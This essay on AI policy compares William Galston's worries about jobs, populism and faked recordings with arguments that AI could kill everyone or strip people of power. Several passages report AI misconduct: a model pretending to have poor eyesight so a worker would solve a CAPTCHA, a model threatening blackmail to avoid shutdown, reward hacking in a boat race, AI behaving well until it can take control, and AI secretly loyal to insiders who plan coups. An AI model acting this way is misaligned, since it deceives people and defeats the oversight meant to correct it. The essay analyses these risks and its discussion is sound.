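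So far, the revolt against AI has mostly been about data centers and surveillance cameras rather than office work. Galston's column appeared on the day of the November 2025 off-year elections, in which many voters objected to data centers and their demand for electricity (Fortune, 2025). By the following summer, candidates of both parties had joined the opposition, which had also spread to AI-powered licence plate cameras (Semafor's *The year tech started losing*).

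Galston's own account of political speech may explain the delay. When a factory closes, its workers lose their jobs together and know whom to blame, but a graduate who sends out two hundred applications and gets no replies may assume the fault is personal. On Galston's theory, one persuasive speaker could change this quickly. He has not applied the theory to AI in this way, but it fits the missing jobs better than the comparison with factory closures.

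### Would a revolt threaten liberal democracy?

Voters who throw out a government over unemployment are using liberal democracy as intended. Galston's worry would come true only if they turned to anti-pluralist leaders, and the voting studies provide little evidence on whether they do. Autor and colleagues found that, among areas exposed to the same shock, those with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Economic loss seems to make people want change, and local politics then determines what kind.

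The revolt against industrial capitalism in the late nineteenth century is a hopeful precedent. William Jennings Bryan lost three presidential elections, yet by 1914, according to Michael Solon's *Preparing for AI Counterrevolution*, nearly all of his once radical programme had become law, including two of the People's Party's demands, the income tax and the direct election of senators. Solon regards much of this as a mistake, but his account shows that a movement of people angry at losing out from economic change got what it wanted through legislation and constitutional amendments. Elections and the courts continued to function even as the country's institutions changed a great deal.

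Other cases went worse. Europe took most of a century to adjust to the Industrial Revolution and went through several revolutions in the process. The New Deal stayed within the constitution, but Franklin Roosevelt was under pressure from the Louisiana populist Huey Long and others. Mass unemployment gives such leaders an audience, but it doesn't guarantee that they win.

Galston's view that immigration did more than economics to set off populism also makes the prediction less certain. If he is right, the loss of factory jobs became dangerous when it combined with a dispute over who belonged to the nation. Losing office jobs to software does not obviously start such a dispute, though a politician could start one by blaming foreign programmers. The software's owners are a more natural target. A movement to tax AI companies heavily or break them up does not have to be anti-pluralist, any more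 than a campaign to tax the rich does.

Graduates would be unusual recruits to populism, since in Galston's account they are the elite that populist voters resent. Their advantage in unemployment rates over workers without degrees has already narrowed, according to a Burning Glass analysis discussed in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026). This might reduce the class division that Galston blames for so much resentment, or it might leave both groups resentful.

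### Concentrated technological power

A few companies or people may end up controlling AI and the wealth and influence it brings. Galston says little about this. The $360 billion in his column comes from only four firms, and he mentions that the chipmaker Nvidia had just become the first company worth $5 trillion, but he uses these figures to show how fast AI is arriving. His political pluralism seems to give him grounds for concern, but he developed it mainly to limit the state and has not applied it to AI companies.

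Bell and Korinek (2024) make this argument more fully in *AI's economic peril to democracy*. They consider the possibility that a small group captures the gains from AI while human labour loses value. The resulting inequality would harm democracy by giving the rich more influence over policy and making everyone else more discontented and open to populism. A weakened democracy would then be less able to tax or regulate the rich, so inequality would rise further. Bell and Korinek think a sudden loss of jobs to AI could speed up this cycle, until society settles into much wider income gaps and ordinary citizens have little political voice.

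Galston's column is about the discontent. The influence of the rich is a separate danger that could grow without any revolt. It could also make Galston's hopes harder to achieve. If a few AI companies came to dominate politics, populists' claims about a corrupt elite would be closer to the truth, and it would be harder to persuade voters to reject the rest of the populist view.

AI companies may already be starting to shape the response to job losses. OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour working week, a public wealth fund and a tax on automation, and Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds and taxes on computing power. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* compares such plans to a settlement offer made by one side before negotiations have begun. The proposals would cost the companies money, so they are not obviously selfish. But the companies would be choosing the terms of everyone else's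 compensation, and the public might reject even generous terms for that reason.

Bell and Korinek would encourage AI that assists workers, strengthen unions, stop the tax system from favouring machines over employees, and enforce antitrust law. They also want limits on the political influence of wealth. If AI eventually removes the need for much human work, they would distribute income in other ways, without requiring people to work for it. Galston differs from them here because he values work for more than its wages. Such payments could stop the cycle that Bell and Korinek describe without removing the humiliation that Galston thinks drives populism.

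According to the summary of their essay in Journal of Democracy's *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, Danielle Allen and E. Glen Weyl argue that advanced AI could lead to the collapse of democratic control over key state functions, or else concentrate political and economic power in the hands of a few. They conclude that avoiding both will take new ways of governing. If a benefits agency relied on a private AI system its officials didn't understand, for example, voters could replace the government and the same system might still determine who gets paid. This could happen without any populists, and without the majority attacking anyone's rights. Galston's theory is mainly about majorities that refuse to accept limits, so it is less useful for understanding a majority that can no longer get its decisions carried out.

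### The case against intervention

Solon and Galston draw opposite lessons from the history of farming. The share of Americans who farm fell from 75 percent in 1800 to 1.5 percent, and the country became far richer. Real wages rose by 62 percent between 1865 and 1900. In 1980 a news agency warned that more workers would soon lose their jobs to computers, but the economy added 41 million jobs over the next two decades. Solon also doubts that the gains from AI will go only to a few, because 58 percent of American households own shares, directly or through funds.

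In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, published in the Wall Street Journal, Solon and the former senator Phil Gramm question the consensus behind large new programmes of training, unemployment assistance and income support. They argue that earlier programmes of this kind did little for the workers who had to change jobs, and made the change more costly for society. They believe the country gains most when workers and capital move quickly to new uses.

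They may well be right about total employment. Ramírez and colleagues also think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Someone who loses an accounting job in Ohio can't take a nursing job in Arizona without a nursing licence. Share ownership doesn't remove the worry about power either, since a saver with a few thousand dollars in a pension fund has no real say in how an AI company behaves.

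The objection to large programmes is stronger, but it does not rule out better ones. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* calls for targeted policies that adapt as AI's effects become clear. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* offers a costed scheme to protect workers who lose out. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to spend some of the revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in care, education and public services. This is close to what Galston recommended in 2018, though a graduate who trained for finance might not feel that a job in a care home restored their status.

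Solon's history supports Galston's political argument. Solon's own figures show that wages were rising strongly when Bryan's supporters revolted, and he expects AI to produce another "coalition of the harmed". He advises the industry to talk about past successes and avoid discussing compensation for the losers, or not to talk at all. Politicians treated factory workers in much the same way in the 2000s, and by Galston's account this made the workers angrier.

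## How Galston's concerns compare with fears for human survival

Some researchers expect AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. If they are right, lost jobs and disputed recordings are minor problems by comparison. These researchers regard AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Galston wrote about their view in his August 2025 column and returned to the subject in September 2026 on Brookings' TechTank podcast, where he discussed current AI safety proposals with the host, Darrell West, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* collects its scholars' views on the risks and on what regulation is needed.

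### Galston on the "doomsayers"

The column is mostly about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of AI for decades. Galston picks out two of his fears: that an AI might develop goals at odds with those of its creators, which researchers call misalignment, and that it might improve itself faster than people could bring it under control. Galston writes that the dangers "can't be disregarded", but he finds Yudkowsky's alarmism excessive.

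Galston complained that Yudkowsky wrote as though nobody else were thinking about the problem, when Google researchers had recently published a long assessment with strategies against misalignment. He also pointed out that experts disagree. The AI Futures Project had explored scenarios in which superhuman AI controls or exterminates humanity. By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people can keep control of AI as they have of other technologies. Galston doubted that human-level AI was within reach or that progress was speeding up. He wanted companies, officials and experts to avoid both complacency and panic.

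Google's research is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, since a company that plans defences against misalignment presumably thinks it could happen. Disagreement among experts is a reason to be unsure whether AI could kill everyone, but that uncertainty is not very reassuring. The doubt about the pace of progress has held up worst, because AI has advanced a good deal since August 2025, so the column is not a reliable guide to what Galston thinks now.

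Galston was more troubled by the harm chatbots were already doing. Some had failed to recognise suicidal thoughts in people who used them as therapists, and others had reinforced users' delusions. He says these harms arise because the AI is too closely aligned with what its users want. Many alignment researchers would instead say that developers wanted a helpful product but, by rewarding pleasing answers in training, produced one that flatters its users. On that description, the chatbots are a small-scale example of the problem that worries Yudkowsky.

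### The case for loss of control

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), beginning with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system's outputs score well, rather than writing the rules it follows, and nobody can yet work out the system's aims from those numbers. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, discusses this contrast between systems that people grow and systems that they craft.

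An AI can score well in training without acquiring the right aims. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favored those of our ancestors who left more descendants. Evolution gave them a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, but people later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that went along with helpfulness in training but later does not.

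Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without anyone switching the system off. An AI much more intelligent than people would therefore have a reason to take control, even if it felt no hostility towards them. It would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so good behaviour in earlier tests would prove little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson summarises the warning that such an AI might kill everyone in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with.

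Weaker systems have done things that look like the early steps. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a program that learned to collect points by driving in circles instead of finishing a boat race. When GPT-4 was asked to get past a test meant to keep out bots, it pretended to have poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve the test. In a fictional test scenario, one of Anthropic's models threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down.

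These cases make misalignment credible, but they don't establish that everyone will die. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and try again. A system whose aims are slightly wrong might be a nuisance without killing anyone. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, declines to judge much of the argument because experts disagree so widely, though it agrees that developers are proceeding recklessly. The argument matters even if extinction is uncertain, since a one in twenty chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

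### How the two dangers differ

Galston fears for liberal democracy, meaning majority rule within constitutional limits. If it failed, nearly everyone would still be alive and could try to win their rights back. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI will kill everyone, which would also prevent later generations from existing.

In Galston's account, people do the harm. Politicians lie about recordings, speakers turn resentment against a supposed enemy, and voters go along with them. AI makes the lies easier to believe and adds to the resentment. Those who fear for human survival, such as Yudkowsky, expect the AI itself to do the harm, largely regardless of whether its owners are good people. A perfectly obedient AI would remove Yudkowsky's main fear but leave most of Galston's, because a demagogue could use it.

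The dangers Galston describes have partly arrived, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date for superintelligence. A Brookings commentary from July 2025 treated superintelligence as remote, citing a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The commentary also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement is now out of date, which weakens the commentary's case for dealing with other harms first, because much of that case depended on there being plenty of time.

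Democracies sometimes recover. Polish voters removed a populist government in 2023 after eight years, and Spain became a democracy after almost four decades of dictatorship. Because extinction is permanent, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the usual method of letting a technology fail and then fixing it. They ask for an international ban on building superintelligence, under which governments would monitor large collections of advanced chips and, as a last resort, destroy secret ones by force. Galston's remedies are much milder. The 24-hour verification team, for instance, would let some fakes through and could learn from its mistakes.

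Galston's own theory would not rule out a stronger measure, such as a ban, because it lets governments override people's liberty to prevent the great evils, and extinction must be one of them. It would still require good evidence that the danger was real, and limits on whoever enforced the ban.

### Do the two concerns compete?

Galston's concerns and fears for human survival might compete for attention. In September 2026, Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* discussed whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. They don't seem to be doing so among the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned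 them more. Legislators have limited time, however, so a bill on one danger may still displace a bill on the other.

The remedies conflict more directly. A ban on superintelligence needs an authority that can find and close data centers, probably using secret intelligence. A president who resisted legal limits could use the same authority against a rival's company or a critic's server. Spreading AI widely would guard against that abuse but make a ban much harder to enforce. Governments inspect nuclear material without becoming tyrannies, so the conflict may be manageable, though much less so where courts and legislatures are already weak.

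Narayanan and Kapoor would settle this conflict in favour of resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well, and because people will not hand important decisions to a system that has failed at minor ones. They think restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and leave society exposed if any of those developers failed. They would strengthen the foundations of democracy instead. They say AI may weaken foundations such as the free press and fair labour markets, which are very nearly Galston's two subjects.

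Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience is attractive because it helps whether or not superintelligence is coming. A country with trusted news and secure workers would also cope better with a financial crisis or a pandemic. But resilience works only if people survive to recover. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a healthy press would help mostly by persuading voters to support a ban in time. The case for putting institutions first therefore depends on AI remaining controllable. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument that it will on mainly the history of earlier technologies, none of which could plan.

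### When a weakened democracy becomes a catastrophe

The contrast is sharpest if extinction comes suddenly, from an AI that seizes control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, companies need customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who treat all these people badly eventually run short of money or obedience.

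AI could gradually remove that dependence. Each company that replaces staff with cheaper software acts sensibly, and so does each government that automates an office. As wages shrink, governments draw more of their revenue from AI companies and have less reason to please voters. Companies then use their greater influence to obtain rules that speed up automation. People could lose the ability to change the course of their society without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. They also think it might end in extinction if the economy stopped providing what people need to live.

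States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Many of them tax their citizens lightly and ignore them, as the argument predicts. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. A government that doesn't need its people's labour can still answer to them, at least if strong institutions are in place before the oil revenue arrives. But Norway still needs its workers for most other things, so its example is only partly reassuring.

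A small group might also take power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the need for helpers has always made coups difficult. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to come to work. A leader with enough AI systems could do without these helpers. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or secretly loyal to a company insider who trained them to be. One group might also have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan the coup and design weapons.

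The two problems that concern Galston would make such a coup easier, though this argument goes well beyond his columns. Suppose a recording emerged of a president ordering military AI to keep legislators out of the capitol. Supporters who thought it was fake would have no reason to object, and those who believed it might still not object if they thought the opposition was illegitimate. Spain recovered after its dictator died, but a regime that no longer needed soldiers or officials might outlast any one ruler. The damage would then be permanent, as existential risk requires.

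On these accounts, the erosion of liberal democracy is an early stage of one kind of existential catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks and how they interact, which supports treating the dangers together. The dangers also overlap in practice, because an auditor who could discover that an AI was secretly loyal to its manufacturer could probably use similar methods to discover that it had goals of its own.

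Sound institutions make it more likely that a society will regulate AI well, but they don't solve the technical problem of alignment. A superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be just as deadly if a flourishing democracy built it, and competition between companies in democracies might lead someone to build it.

### The accord of September 2026

Governments and companies have so far chosen something weaker than either side wants. In mid-September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new safety commitments amid talk of a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). On September 29 President Trump signed an accord with AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments.

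Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In September, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he had already argued against relying on self-regulation and stressed the need to make AI laboratories decide in the public interest. His objection seems right, because a company that sets the limits of its own oversight can leave out problems it would rather not know about. A later president could also drop the pact, since Congress never made it law.

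Galston's verification team has the same weakness, since news outlets and platforms would join by voluntary pledge. But the stakes are lower, and outsiders could see at once if a network kept broadcasting a video the team had ruled false. Outsiders can't easily see whether a company has properly tested an unreleased model, so the case for binding rules is stronger in AI safety.

The accord also goes less far than much of the public seems to want. An NBC News poll cited by City Journal found that 57 percent of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent thought the opposite. In a survey by the left-leaning firm Blue Rose Research, AI had risen in political importance to voters faster than dozens of other issues, including the war in the Middle East. A Brookings podcast discussed findings that the public worries about AI more than experts do, though both groups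 want more control over it.

These polls don't measure which danger people would deal with first. Someone who thinks the risks outweigh the benefits may be worried about extinction or about a daughter losing her job. City Journal also describes the backlash as uniting progressives and conservatives, which would make this a rare subject on which legislators could act without one side defeating the other.

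### What evidence would favour each view

Fears of losing control of AI would be more justified if systems kept hiding their aims or resisting correction after developers had tried hard to train this out of them, especially if more capable systems did so more often. The fears would be less justified if this behaviour became rarer as systems improved and researchers could confirm why by examining the systems' internal workings. Good behaviour alone would not be enough evidence, because a deceptive system would also behave well.

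Galston's view would gain support if false denials of genuine videos began to work reliably, or if places that lost many office jobs turned to leaders who treat their opponents as enemies of the people. It would lose support if voters who lost their jobs backed ordinary parties with plans for higher taxes or new training. The signs of gradual disempowerment would be more mundane, such as governments depending less on taxing people's earnings or officials losing the ability to overrule the software they use.

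Elections will test Galston's predictions every few years, and a country that finds he was right can still respond. If Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction came true, nobody would be left to learn from it, so governments have to decide how much to do based on warning signs. This gives them a reason to act on weaker evidence than Galston's concerns would require, but it doesn't by itself justify every measure proposed in the name of survival.
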